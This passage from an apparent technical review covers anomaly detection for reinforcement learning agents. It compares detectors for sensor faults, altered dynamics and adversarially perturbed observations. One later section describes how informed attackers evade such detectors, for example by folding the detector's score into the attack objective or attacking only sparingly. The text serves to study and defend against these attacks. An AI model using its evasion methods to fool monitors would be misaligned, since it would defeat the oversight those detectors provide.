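Measuring the distance to the nearest stored example avoids this problem. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) ran a policy on a real robot under normal conditions, recorded images from its wrist camera, and fine-tuned a network to turn each image into a feature vector. During operation, their detector raises an alarm when the current image is too far from every stored one. An off-the-shelf feature network gave worse detection than the fine-tuned one. To set the threshold, they labelled a second batch of normal and abnormal images and picked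 the distance with the highest F-score, although they note that normal images alone would be enough.

After an alarm, the robots paused, moved slightly or started again. Success rates rose for an arm reaching for a door handle with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and for an arm placing objects with a general-purpose policy. However, the robots sometimes started a recovery when they could have carried on. The higher success rates are good evidence that the whole system works but weaker evidence that the detector does, since a second attempt can succeed even after a false alarm. The method also needs more computation as the number of stored images grows, unless the designer removes some or uses an approximate search.

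*A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Selby and Staley, 2022) uses random network distillation, which doesn't require storing examples. One network has random, fixed parameters, and a second network learns to reproduce its outputs on the states the agent visits in training. The two networks' outputs should match on familiar states and differ on new ones, so the difference measures novelty.

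The method was tested on the arcade game Breakout, with a policy trained on a black background and then run on progressively lighter greys. At first it separated the backgrounds poorly, because the trained network had learned to reproduce the fixed network's output so well that the two also matched on backgrounds absent from the training data. Passing the fixed network's output $p$ through a sine function, $\sin(\beta p)$, made it harder to reproduce away from the training data. This improved the separation markedly, most of all with $\beta = 3$. The metric then clearly flagged every background except the darkest grey, which it flagged only in some cases.

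The researchers chose $\beta$ with the same kind of colour change as in the test, and they concede that a designer can't do this for unforeseen changes. They also expect changes in the game's dynamics to be very difficult to detect with such features, because these changes may barely affect how the game looks.

### Prediction error

A dynamics model can reveal sensor faults that barely change the distribution of individual observations. Suppose the lander's tilt normally varies with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and a model can predict the next tilt to within about 0.1 degrees. If a faulty sensor then adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the average Mahalanobis score of the tilt rises only from 1 to 26/25 = 1.04. The average squared prediction error rises from 0.01 to about 2.01, because the noise corrupts both the reading used to make the prediction and the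 next reading, which the prediction is compared with.

A constant offset of 3 degrees instead makes the squared prediction error jump to about 9 at the step where the offset begins. The error then returns almost to normal, because from then on both readings are wrong by the same amount. The Mahalanobis score rises only to 1.36 on average but stays there as long as the fault lasts. If the offset is already present when the flight begins, the prediction error never jumps.

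An early paper, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021), trained a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, on sequences of observations and monitored its prediction errors. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, criticise the earlier paper's tests for relying only on noisy observations. They argue that sensor noise doesn't change the dynamics and that older methods can handle it, so a detector for reinforcement learning should look for changes in the dynamics.

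The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) predicts the next state from the current state and the action. The designer trains its five neural networks on transitions recorded while the policy runs under normal conditions. Each network starts from different random parameters and trains on a different random resample of the data. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the next state, so it can represent inherently noisy transitions.

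At each step, the detector draws 200 possible next states, called particles, from each network's prediction. It compares all 1,000 with the state that actually follows:

$$d(\hat{s}, s_{t+1}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\hat{s}_i - s_{t+1,i}\right)^2$$

$$h_t = \operatorname{aggr}\left\{ d\big(\hat{s}^{(b,k)}, s_{t+1}\big) : b = 1, \dots, 5; \; k = 1, \dots, 200 \right\}$$

Here $\hat{s}^{(b,k)}$ is particle $k$ from network $b$, $n$ is the number of values in the state, and $\operatorname{aggr}$ is a rule that combines 1,000 errors into one score. The detector raises an alarm when $h_t$ reaches a threshold set using normal transitions that the networks didn't train on. Haider and colleagues made PEDM a one-step detector because learned models predict well only over short horizons.

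The combining rule matters, as Haider and colleagues point out. If it is the mean, then for a state with a single number $s$ the score approaches

$$h = (\bar{\mu} - s)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_b(\mu_b) + \overline{\sigma_b^2}$$

where $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the mean and variance that network $b$ predicts, and a bar denotes an average over the five networks. The first term is the error of the average prediction. The second is the disagreement among the networks. If they predict 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 and the outcome is 10, the average prediction is perfect but this term adds 2, so an unfamiliar state can raise the score even when the outcome is close to the forecast. (The formula also shows that with the mean there is no need to draw particles, which saves most of the arithmetic.)

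The third term, the noise that the networks predict, can hide anomalies. In steady flight, a network might predict a standard deviation of 0.01. An outcome that is off by 0.1, ten standard deviations, would score about 0.01. At touchdown, the network might predict a standard deviation of 1, and an outcome exactly as predicted would score 1. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging normal landings would miss the anomaly in flight. The reward tests of Greenberg and Mannor avoid the equivalent problem by giving noisy steps less weight, and dividing each squared error by its predicted variance would have a similar effect here.

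### How well prediction error works

Nasvytis and colleagues tested PEDM on five dynamics faults in Cart-Pole and in Reacher, a simulated arm that must bring its tip to a target. The faults were scaled actions, noisy actions, offset actions, a changed body mass and an outside force, each at a milder and a stronger setting. In Cart-Pole, PEDM's AUROC was 0.90 to 1.0 at the stronger settings and 0.59 to 0.82 at the milder ones. In Reacher, its AUROC at the stronger settings was 0.95 or more for four of the faults, but only 0.56 for the changed mass.

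The design of such a test can make a detector look better than it is. Haider and colleagues start each fault at a random step, let it run to the end of the episode, and pool the steps from 100 episodes, so late steps are faulty much more often than early ones. If the starting points are spread evenly, a useless detector that outputs the step number gets an AUROC of 5/6, or 0.83. Any detector whose score drifts upwards during a normal episode therefore gets an inflated AUROC. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites one such detector, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the comparison matched steps by time.

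Drift doesn't seem to be the main reason for PEDM's results. Haider and colleagues plot an example in which a simulated arm has to push an object. The particles' errors stay low for 50 steps and rise sharply as soon as an outside force acts on the arm. The 2026 paper also calls PEDM the most robust detector in its comparison among those that take the action into account.

PEDM needs enough normal transitions to train its five networks, and it must run all five at every step. The networks learn only from one policy's transitions, so a harmless change of policy can lead to states where they predict poorly.

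Detection also depends on which action is recorded. If the record holds the commanded action, a stuck engine produces a prediction error because the lander doesn't respond to the command as expected. If the record holds what the engine actually did, the lander moves as predicted and the score stays normal. The score also stays normal at first when someone alters the policy, because bad actions still have their usual consequences. A model that predicts from state and action will show no unusual prediction error until those actions lead to unfamiliar states.

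Some agents already have a world model, which learns to predict the environment so that the agent can use the predictions to plan or train. *A Simple Way to Incorporate Novelty Detection in World Models* (2023) uses the mismatch between predicted and observed states as an anomaly score, so the detector requires little beyond what the agent has already learned. However, an agent that keeps updating its world model after deployment may learn the faulty dynamics too, and its anomaly score would then return to normal while the fault remains.

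Subtle changes are hard for this whole family of methods to detect. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, modelled transitions in CARLA, a driving simulator, and report that their method detects subtle changes in dynamics with few false positives. They describe their evaluation as preliminary.

### Uncertainty estimates

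A detector can measure the uncertainty in the agent's own outputs instead of predicting the next state. It usually does this by obtaining several outputs for the same observation and measuring their spread. In an ensemble, the outputs come from several networks trained from different starting parameters. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time. DropConnect switches off random connections instead. The spread should be larger where there was less training data.

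In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) compared the three methods, which had hardly any common test at the time. They changed gravity, masses, lengths and forces in Cart-Pole and Pendulum, and computed AUROC only on the versions in which the trained agent failed. They also corrupted the images in the video game Pong.

| Method | Best AUROC in Cart-Pole | Best AUROC in Pendulum |
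|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.619 |
| DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.726 |
| Dropout | 0.780 | 0.727 |

They concluded that ensembles work best overall, partly because their results varied least between trials. But these figures are each method's best result on any altered version, not averages. Cart-Pole had 90 possible versions, and the two highest scores came from a pole four times the normal length and from gravity at eight times normal strength. In Pendulum, the spread of the dropout outputs often passed the alarm threshold in the middle of normal episodes.

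The method did less well in later tests. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) tested DropConnect and UBOOD, a detector based on dropout, in four environments. DropConnect's AUROC for detecting altered physics ranged from 0.548 to 0.750, and UBOOD's from 0.376 to 0.669. UBOOD's lowest result, on a simulated four-legged robot, is well below chance, which means its scores there tended to be lower under altered physics than under normal physics. UBOOD was much better at recognising rarely visited states under normal physics, with AUROCs from 0.755 to 0.877.

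This pattern arises because the spread of the outputs depends only on the current observation. If wind pushes the lander sideways through positions and speeds it has often had before, the outputs are as close together as they would be without wind. Altered physics raises the score only if it first leads the agent to unfamiliar observations. Even then, networks of similar design can extrapolate in similar ways and give nearly the same wrong answer.

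Uncertainty about future reward can give an early warning that a transition model misses. An ordinary transition can lead towards states with very uncertain outcomes, and that uncertainty carries back into the value estimate for the current state. Prashant and colleagues count such a transition as normal, though they note that trouble may follow.

An ensemble of five policies takes roughly five times as much training as a single policy. Dropout needs only one network, but that network has to run many times per decision, and the designer has to build dropout in before training. Santhanam and colleagues object to tying the monitor to the policy in this way, because a change to one then forces changes to the other. None of these methods is easy to add to a frozen policy supplied by someone else.

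### Density and reconstruction error

A density detector estimates how common each state is in the reference data and gives rare states high scores. Such a detector can also catch dynamics faults indirectly, as one did with the lander's stuck engine.

Detectors that score states one at a time, such as density detectors and the Mahalanobis distance, don't take the order of states into account, so shuffling the steps of a flight would not change any step's score. These detectors therefore miss faults that change only the timing or order of normal states, such as delayed observations, at least until the policy reacts to the old readings and flies into unusual states.

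Reconstruction detectors estimate how rare an input is from how badly an autoencoder rebuilds it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. After training on normal data, it should rebuild normal inputs well and unusual ones badly, so the reconstruction error can act as the anomaly score. However, an autoencoder that generalises well may also rebuild a faulty input accurately, which would give that input a low anomaly score.

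Prashant and colleagues apply this idea to transitions. Their detector, COTD, uses five conditional autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct the next state using the current state as context. The reconstruction error depends on whether the next state is plausible given the current one, so the order of states matters again. Unlike PEDM, COTD doesn't receive the action. It learns which next states normally follow under the policy, so its score could rise if the policy began to choose strange actions in familiar states, even if the physics hadn't changed.

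They tested it in Lunar Lander, Cart-Pole, Pendulum and the four-legged robot, with 1,000 normal episodes, 500 with random disturbances to the actions and 500 with random changes to the physics in each. To test for unfamiliar states, they compared states that the agent visited often with ones it rarely reached, such as those with high speeds. Averaged over the four environments, the AUROCs were:

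| Detector | Unfamiliar states | Altered physics | Disturbed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COTD | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| PEDM | not tested | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DEXTER | not tested | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| DropConnect | 0.63 | 0.64 | not tested |
| UBOOD | 0.83 | 0.56 | not tested |

COTD was the only detector tested on all three, and it did reasonably well on each. Its lead over PEDM on altered physics came almost entirely from Lunar Lander and Cart-Pole. On the four-legged robot and Pendulum, the two scored within 0.01 of each other. DEXTER, which scores windows of time instead of single transitions, was slightly better on disturbed actions. All the figures for changed dynamics are well below the 0.90 or more that PEDM reached against strong faults in Cart-Pole, partly because random changes to the physics include many small ones.

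### What the guarantee covers

Prashant and colleagues also claim a statistical guarantee for COTD. They sort the reconstruction errors recorded on normal transitions and set the threshold at the error that a share $\delta$ of them fall below. COTD raises an alarm when all five autoencoders have errors at or above the threshold. They state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of $1 - \delta$, which would be valuable if it held in the sense most readers will assume.

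With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is so low that 95% of the errors on normal transitions exceed it. A single autoencoder would catch at least 95% of faulty transitions, as long as faults don't make the errors smaller, but it would also raise an alarm on 95% of normal ones.

They acknowledge that guaranteeing a high true-positive rate leads to a high false-positive rate, so they use five autoencoders to reduce false positives. But requiring all five errors to be high also reduces true positives. If the five errors were independent and a fault did not change them, the detector would flag $0.95^5$, or 77%, of both normal and faulty transitions, below the guaranteed 95%.

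Normal data show how large errors get in normal operation, so they can be used to limit false alarms, as in the conformal version of the Mahalanobis detector. But they don't show how large errors will be under an unrecorded fault, so calibration on normal data alone can't guarantee that a detector will catch such a fault unless it flags nearly everything. The AUROCs in the table are unaffected because they don't depend on the guarantee.

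These detectors also require computation. *DEEDEE* (2025) argues that detectors like COTD require training and calibrating generative models, and that they suffer when the model fits badly or reconstructs poorly. It proposes using simple features of the episode instead, with computation that grows only in proportion to the episode's length and the number of values in the state. It reports equal or better accuracy on standard tests, though this is a claim about its own method. Prashant and colleagues found that predicting two steps ahead made detection more accurate than predicting one, but delayed the alarm.

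### Which signal for which fault

To choose a signal, a designer should first identify the faults that would do the most damage. For a spacecraft with unreliable engines, a dynamics model that receives the commanded action is the obvious choice. For a camera robot in a building that people keep rearranging, distance in feature space is simpler and probably better. Running one detector of each kind covers more faults than running two of the same kind, but causes more false alarms unless the designer raises both thresholds.

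The table covers four of the signals described so far. "Indirect" means that the signal reacts only if the fault drives the system into states that are rare in the reference data. A policy that compensates well for the fault may keep the system out of those states. Rewards are marked "late" because, even when they are available and correct, they react only after performance has dropped.

| Fault | Rewards | Distance or density of single states | Prediction error, given state and action | Spread of the agent's outputs |
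|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Late | Weak if the noise is small beside normal variation | Strong if the model is accurate | Weak if the noise is small |
| Constant sensor offset | Late | Lasting, but weak if the offset is small | Mainly at the step where it begins | Weak if the offset is small |
| Delayed observation | Late | Indirect | Some, when the actions change quickly | Indirect |
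| Altered gravity, mass or wind | Late | Indirect | Direct, but weak if the change is small | Indirect |
| Stuck or weak engine | Late | Indirect | Direct if the record holds the commanded action; otherwise indirect | Indirect |
| New surroundings, same physics | Late | Direct, if the features register the difference | Only where the model predicts badly | Direct, unless the outputs extrapolate alike |
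| Altered policy, same physics | Late | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect, if the monitored networks are themselves intact |

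## Detecting manipulated inputs and adversarial opponents

An attacker looks for the input change that does the most damage for its size, so a tiny change can greatly alter what the agent does.

Suppose a policy sees an 84-by-84-pixel image, with brightness between 0 and 1, and computes its score for an action as a weighted sum of the 7,056 pixels. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.01 typically changes the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × √7,056 = 0.0084, because most of the shifts cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each shift so that their effects all add up, which changes the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × 7,056 = 0.71, or 84 times as much for shifts of the same size. Real policies aren't weighted sums, but they often behave much like them over such small changes.

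Experiments also show a clear gap between random noise and deliberate perturbations. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) attacked agents trained with three learning algorithms on each of three Atari games (Pong, Breakout and Freeway). Random noise of up to 0.01 per pixel caused no significant drop in the return. Deliberate perturbations within the same limit destroyed the agent's performance in eight of the nine combinations of game and algorithm.

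A detector that only measures how far an observation is from normal may well miss a change this small. But an attacker has to change the policy's actions to do harm, so most detectors for manipulated inputs look for the effect on the policy instead. They assume the policy itself is sound, with no planted trigger. The main ones date from 2017 to 2023, and their results are best treated as historical.

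### Visual foresight

One way to expose a manipulated frame is to compare it with the frame the agent should have seen. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, train a network to predict the current frame $\hat{x}_t$ from the previous frames and actions. The policy then computes its action probabilities twice, once for the observed frame $x_t$ and once for the predicted frame, and the anomaly score is the distance between the two results:

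$$D_t = \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid x_t) - \pi(a \mid \hat{x}_t)\big|$$

Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% on the predicted frame. If the observed frame is clean, the probabilities might be 75%, 15% and 10%, for a score of 0.1. If an attacker has made the policy prefer the second action, the probabilities might be 10%, 80% and 10%, for a score of 1.4. In both cases, the predicted and observed frames could look identical to a person. Comparing actions instead of pixels reveals the attack because the attacker relies on the policy's sensitivity to small changes in its input.

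Lin and colleagues tested their method, visual foresight, on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. They trained a frame predictor for each game on a million frames, then attacked half of all steps with three kinds of attack, each limited to 0.003 per pixel (less than one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image). They counted only perturbations that changed the agent's action as attacks to catch, which is sensible for a detector of harm. They compared visual foresight with three detectors that examine one frame at a time. One smooths the image and checks whether the output changes, another is an autoencoder, and the third is a dropout network that processes each frame 30 times. Visual foresight compared favourably with all three in every game.

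After an alarm, the method also lets the agent act on the predicted frame. In these tests, the agent kept a good return even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames. Both the alarm and this response depend on accurate prediction. In Pong, detection improved as the frame predictor did, and Lin and colleagues expect difficulty outside controlled settings, where the next image is harder to predict.

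A later test was much less favourable. Tekgul and Marchal rebuilt visual foresight for Pong and Freeway and measured the average return under five attacks, one of which computes a new perturbation for every state. The others reuse a fixed pattern, either for the rest of an episode or for every episode. These are the results with perturbations of up to 0.01 per pixel:

| Attack | Pong, no defence | Pong, visual foresight | Freeway, no defence | Freeway, visual foresight |
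|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 |
| New perturbation for every state (FGSM) | −21.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| One pattern per episode (OSFW) | −20.0 | −19.7 | 2.0 | 24.1 |
| One pattern for all episodes (UAP-S) | −21.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| One pattern for all episodes (UAP-O) | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
| One pattern for all episodes (OSFW(U)) | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.5 | 20.9 |

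Visual foresight fully restored the return only against the attack that changes from state to state, probably because a fixed pattern also appears in the earlier frames that the predictor uses. Lin and colleagues assumed that perturbations in those frames would do little harm, since the attacker made them to fool the policy and not the predictor. But a predictor that has learned to copy a still background from one frame to the next may copy the pattern too. The policy then makes the same mistake on the predicted and observed frames, so the detection score stays low. A dynamics model has the same problem with a constant sensor offset.

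The retest measured returns, so it doesn't show which attacks the detector missed and which it caught but the predicted frame failed to repair. It does undermine Lin and colleagues' hope that the time needed to compute an attack would protect real-time systems. Adding a precomputed pattern took about 0.027 milliseconds, while the game produces a new frame only every 17 milliseconds.

### The curvature of the loss

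*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) presents a detector that examines how the policy's confidence changes when the observation changes slightly. The detector does not need to predict the next frame.

Let $a^*$ be the action the policy prefers at observation $s$. The loss is $J(s) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$, which is low when the policy is confident. The detector computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the observation, takes a small step $\eta$ in the direction given by the gradient's signs, and compares the actual loss there with what a straight-line extrapolation predicts:

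$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s + \eta) - \big[J(s) + \nabla J(s) \cdot \eta\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \eta^\top H \eta$$

Here $a^*$ stays fixed during the step, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so $\mathcal{L}$ measures curvature. Suppose the loss is 0.10 and the gradient predicts a rise of 0.02, to 0.12. If the loss after the step is 0.09, then $\mathcal{L}$ = 0.09 − 0.12 = −0.03. If the loss after the step is 0.121, then $\mathcal{L}$ = 0.001. The detector raises an alarm when $\mathcal{L}$ is too many standard deviations from its mean in a normal run. With a normal mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.005, the second value is 6.2 standard deviations above the mean. Each check takes one gradient computation and two runs of the policy network.

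The curvature of the loss should differ at a manipulated observation because of how an attacker finds one. The attacker searches for an observation that minimises $f = J + D$, where $J$ is the loss for some wrong action and $D$ penalises distance from the true observation. At a local minimum, $f$ can't curve downwards in any direction. If the curvature of $D$ is at most $c$, then $J$ can't curve downwards by more than $c$, because $D$ could not offset it. A successful attack makes the policy prefer the wrong action, so a detector that measures the curvature of the loss for the preferred action is measuring the curvature of $J$.

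This limit doesn't apply to a normal observation, because training adjusts the network's parameters to suit many observations at once and doesn't move the observations themselves. This argument doesn't prove that normal observations have strong downward curvature. The evidence for that is experimental. $\mathcal{L}$ was negative and fairly constant on normal frames and clearly higher on attacked ones, even for attacks that don't explicitly minimise a function like $f$.

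Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested the detector on seven Atari games and compared it with two others. The first is a simpler version of their detector that adds random noise to the observation and measures the change in loss. The second, by Roth and colleagues, comes from image classification and measures how noise changes the odds between classes. The table gives the lowest and highest true-positive rates across the seven games, at a false-positive rate of 1% per observation.

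| Attack | Curvature | Random noise | Roth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.994–1.000 | 0.413–0.990 | 0.264–0.911 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.910–1.000 | 0.470–0.991 | 0.499–0.929 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.865–1.000 | 0.574–0.997 | 0.517–0.925 |
| DeepFool | 0.860–0.996 | 0.268–0.936 | 0.234–0.611 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.713–0.988 | 0.119–0.785 | 0.004–0.118 |
| Elastic net | 0.687–0.943 | 0.212–0.743 | 0.014–0.210 |

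The Carlini-Wagner and elastic-net attacks are harder to detect because they search for the smallest input change that works. The image detector missed almost all of them, but the curvature detector still caught most.

Lin and colleagues' agents made 15 decisions a second, so a false-positive rate of 1% per observation would produce a false alarm about every seven seconds. An operator would need to combine several observations before acting. The method also requires access to the network's gradients and, in this form, a fixed list of actions.

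### Patterns of action

Tekgul and Marchal propose a detector that records which action follows which, without examining the input or the network. A normal agent's sequences of actions tend to be similar from one episode to the next, and an attack disrupts this pattern.

The designer first runs 12 normal episodes and builds a table of the probability of each action given the previous one. During operation, the detector builds the same kind of table for the current episode and computes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two tables, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The designer uses another 24 normal episodes to set a threshold. The detector raises an alarm when the divergence exceeds this threshold by enough during a window of recent steps.

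For example, suppose an agent that has just moved left normally moves left again 90% of the time and right 10% of the time. In an episode where the split is 85 to 15, the divergence is 0.85 ln(0.85/0.9) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.1) = 0.012. If an attack makes the split 50 to 50, the divergence is 0.51.

At the start of an episode, the table contains so few actions that the divergence is high even without an attack, so the detector ignores the first 400 steps in Pong and the first 60 in Breakout. In Pong, it identified every attacked episode with no false alarms, for all three agents and all five attacks. In Freeway, it did so in 12 of the 15 combinations of agent and attack, and in the other three it missed between 20% and 50% of attacked episodes. Breakout was harder because an attacked game can end in 112 steps. For one Breakout agent, about 30% of the alarms were false under four of the attacks,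 and precision and the true-positive rate were both 0.2 under the fifth. The Freeway and Breakout results don't fit well with the abstract's claim that the technique detects all known adversarial perturbations against such policies.

The tests also used only ten episodes per combination. Tekgul and Marchal chose the window, the threshold and the other settings by F1 score. Computing that score requires attacked episodes, so a designer who didn't know what attack to expect might get worse results.

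The misses in Freeway were fairly harmless. They occurred when the attack changed few of the agent's actions, as few as 20 to 30% in some episodes, and in the case Tekgul and Marchal describe, the return was still high. A detector based on action patterns can therefore be useful despite such misses if the operator is worried about many small mistakes. But a single wrong action at a critical moment would barely change the pattern, so the detector could miss it.

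### Repairing the input

Stopping the agent is often a poor response to a brief attack, especially if the alarm may be false. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) instead adds a detector and a repair network to a trained policy without changing the policy's parameters.

The detector is an autoencoder with a memory of earlier observations, trained on normal sequences. It reconstructs the latest observation and raises an alarm if any value in it differs from the reconstruction by more than a threshold. The policy then receives the output of a second network, the denoiser, instead of the observation. The denoiser learned to recover recorded normal observations from manipulated versions of them. Two of the four attacks could be simulated this way without running a robot under attack, and the other two were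 kept for testing.

They tested the system on five simulated robots, each with one policy trained by the TD3 algorithm and one by PPO. The table gives the average reward for the TD3 policy first, then for the PPO policy. "Worst attack" means whichever of the four attacks reduced the reward most.

| Robot | No attack, with the system | Worst attack, without it | Worst attack, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
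| Hopper | 3,506 / 3,201 | 267 / 217 | 2,219 / 2,615 |
| Walker2d | 4,712 / 3,980 | 187 / −38 | 4,005 / 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,935 / 7,634 | 1,017 / 274 | 8,174 / 3,765 |
| Ant | 5,804 / 5,538 | −893 / −351 | 2,137 / 1,042 |
| Humanoid | 5,438 / 4,429 | 420 / 396 | 4,042 / 1,695 |

The system helped substantially in every case, but the PPO policies for Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid still lost more than 60% of their reward under the worst attack. The detector missed less than 4% of manipulated observations, so most of this loss must come from inadequate repairs.

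In normal operation, the least accurate detector raised a false alarm on 5% of steps. That rate would make a detector unusable if every alarm stopped the robot. Here a false alarm only replaces a good observation with a slightly blurred copy, and the policies kept at least 91% of their normal reward. A detector can therefore be much more sensitive when the response to an alarm is mild.

Xiong and colleagues also compared their system with ATLA, a method that trains a new policy under attack. Their system had a higher average reward under attack for six of the ten policies and a higher worst-case reward for five. The system's main advantage is that it can be trained without letting a real robot fall over.

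### Attackers who know the detector

All the results so far assume that the attacker ignores the detector. An informed attacker can search for an input change that alters the agent's action while keeping the anomaly score low. Many detectors for image classifiers have failed against such attacks, including the one by Roth and colleagues. When Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen applied the attack that had broken that detector to Atari agents, the detector's true-positive rate was below 2% in all six games they tried.

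The original papers on visual foresight and the action-pattern detector did not include such a test. Lin and colleagues argue that an informed attacker would have to start attacking earlier, which is easier to notice, or make the frame predictor produce a manipulated frame, which they thought no existing predictor could do. The fixed patterns in the later test defeated the defence even though they weren't designed to fool the predictor. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that an attacker could evade their detector by attacking less often, which would do less damage, or by steering the agent into a chosen state with only a few perturbations, but they didn't test either approach.

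Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested the curvature detector against an informed attack, which adds the detector's own score to the quantity the attacker minimises. This attack was more effective than the one from the first test. The table compares the detector's true-positive rates against the informed attack and an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, again at a false-positive rate of 1% per observation.

| Game | Ordinary attack | Informed attack |
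|---|---|---|
| River Raid | 0.910 | 0.650 |
| Road Runner | 0.988 | 0.849 |
| Alien | 0.945 | 0.445 |
| Seaquest | 0.723 | 0.381 |
| Boxing | 0.856 | 0.710 |
| Pong | 0.850 | 0.712 |
| Robotank | 0.713 | 0.657 |

Quite a lot of protection remains, though the losses in Alien and Seaquest are serious. Even a detection rate of 0.381 can be useful against an attack that must continue over several observations. It gives an average of 3.8 alarms over ten attacked observations, compared with 0.1 over ten normal ones. An attacker who needs only one well-timed wrong action is much more likely to escape detection.

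Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also limited the attacker to settings in which the attack lost no more than 10% of its impact. They found that perturbations that were harder to detect were less likely to change the action, so an attacker willing to accept a weaker attack could presumably have reduced detection further. The figures are for the best attack they found, and a better one may exist.

Xiong and colleagues tested informed versions of all four of their attacks on all ten policies. The worst result was a 28% drop in reward compared with the uninformed attack. But in 23 of the 40 combinations the reward went up, once by 63%. An informed attacker can always ignore the detector and use the old attack, so knowing more should never weaken the best available attack. Some of the increases may be chance variation between episodes. The rest suggest that the search for informed attacks often failed.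 If so, the 28% drop is a poor guide to what a better attacker could do.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases partly to randomness in the detector and denoiser, which makes the attacker's search harder. Randomness is probably a weak defence, though. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's simpler detector also relies on random noise, and an attack that averaged over the noise cut its true-positive rate by 40% or more in four of the seven games.

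In principle, an attacker with enough control can mount an illusory attack, which keeps the whole sequence of observations statistically close to a normal one.

### Opponents and unusual activations

An agent facing an adversarial opponent still receives correct observations, so there is no separate true frame to predict or restore. The opponent's effect on the agent's network may still be visible, and Gleave and colleagues measured this effect in simulated robot games.

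They recorded the activations in both hidden layers of the victim's network, 128 numbers per step, for 20,000 steps against each opponent. They fitted a mixture of 20 Gaussians, a method related to the Mahalanobis distance, to the activations from games against one normal opponent. The fitted model assigns a likelihood to any new set of activations.

Activations caused by the adversarial opponent had the lowest average likelihood. Those caused by an opponent moving at random were only slightly more likely. Other normal opponents mostly caused activations about as likely as those from new games against the original opponent. The activations caused by the adversary were also more widely dispersed from step to step.

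This is good evidence that adversarial opponents push the network into unusual states, but it does not yet provide a usable alarm. Gleave and colleagues were trying to explain the attack, and they did not set a threshold or measure a false-positive rate. Averages over 20,000 steps can differ clearly even when single steps are nearly indistinguishable. For example, if two sets of normally distributed scores have means a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and the steps are independent, the averages differ by 20 standard errors, but the AUROC for a single step is only 0.56.

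False alarms are a more basic problem. In the humanoid sumo game, unfamiliar normal opponents produced activations as unlikely as those caused by random movement. An alarm built on this model would therefore go off for any new opponent. It would also go off for opponents that move randomly, although they almost never won. Reference data from many different opponents would help prevent false alarms for new normal opponents, but it would also widen the range of activations that count as normal, so an adversary could avoid detection more easily.

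In *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues used a policy network's activations to detect manipulated inputs. They trained a policy for simulated highway driving and altered its input readings to make the car brake, accelerate or keep changing lanes. They then trained 11 standard outlier detectors on the network's activations at 500 normal steps, each from a different episode. At the largest perturbation they tested, nine of the detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for all three attacks, and the other two were between 0.90 and 0.94.

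Pintor and colleagues also report that one of these detectors prevented the crashes caused by the attacks, by stopping the car in the emergency lane at the first alarm. The high AUROCs are better evidence that the signal is useful, because a detector could also prevent crashes by stopping almost every car. They set the false-positive rate at 10%, and the detector checks every step of an episode that can last 40 steps. If false alarms were independent, it would stop 98.5% of normal drives of that length. They suggest that the method might also work for adversarial opponents, but they didn't test that or an attacker who knows the detector.

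An opponent may be able to adapt. When Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against its adversary, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%. A new adversary, trained against the improved victim, won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the victim, whereas the first had made the victim fall without touching it. Nobody has shown what activations an adversary would cause in the victim if its training also penalised it for causing unusual ones.

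### Teammates as detectors

Agents in a team can monitor each other. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) proposes a scheme in which every agent learns to predict its teammates' actions. The scheme can detect an attacker who controls a teammate's actions or feeds it false observations, because it checks only whether the teammate's actions differ from the predictions.

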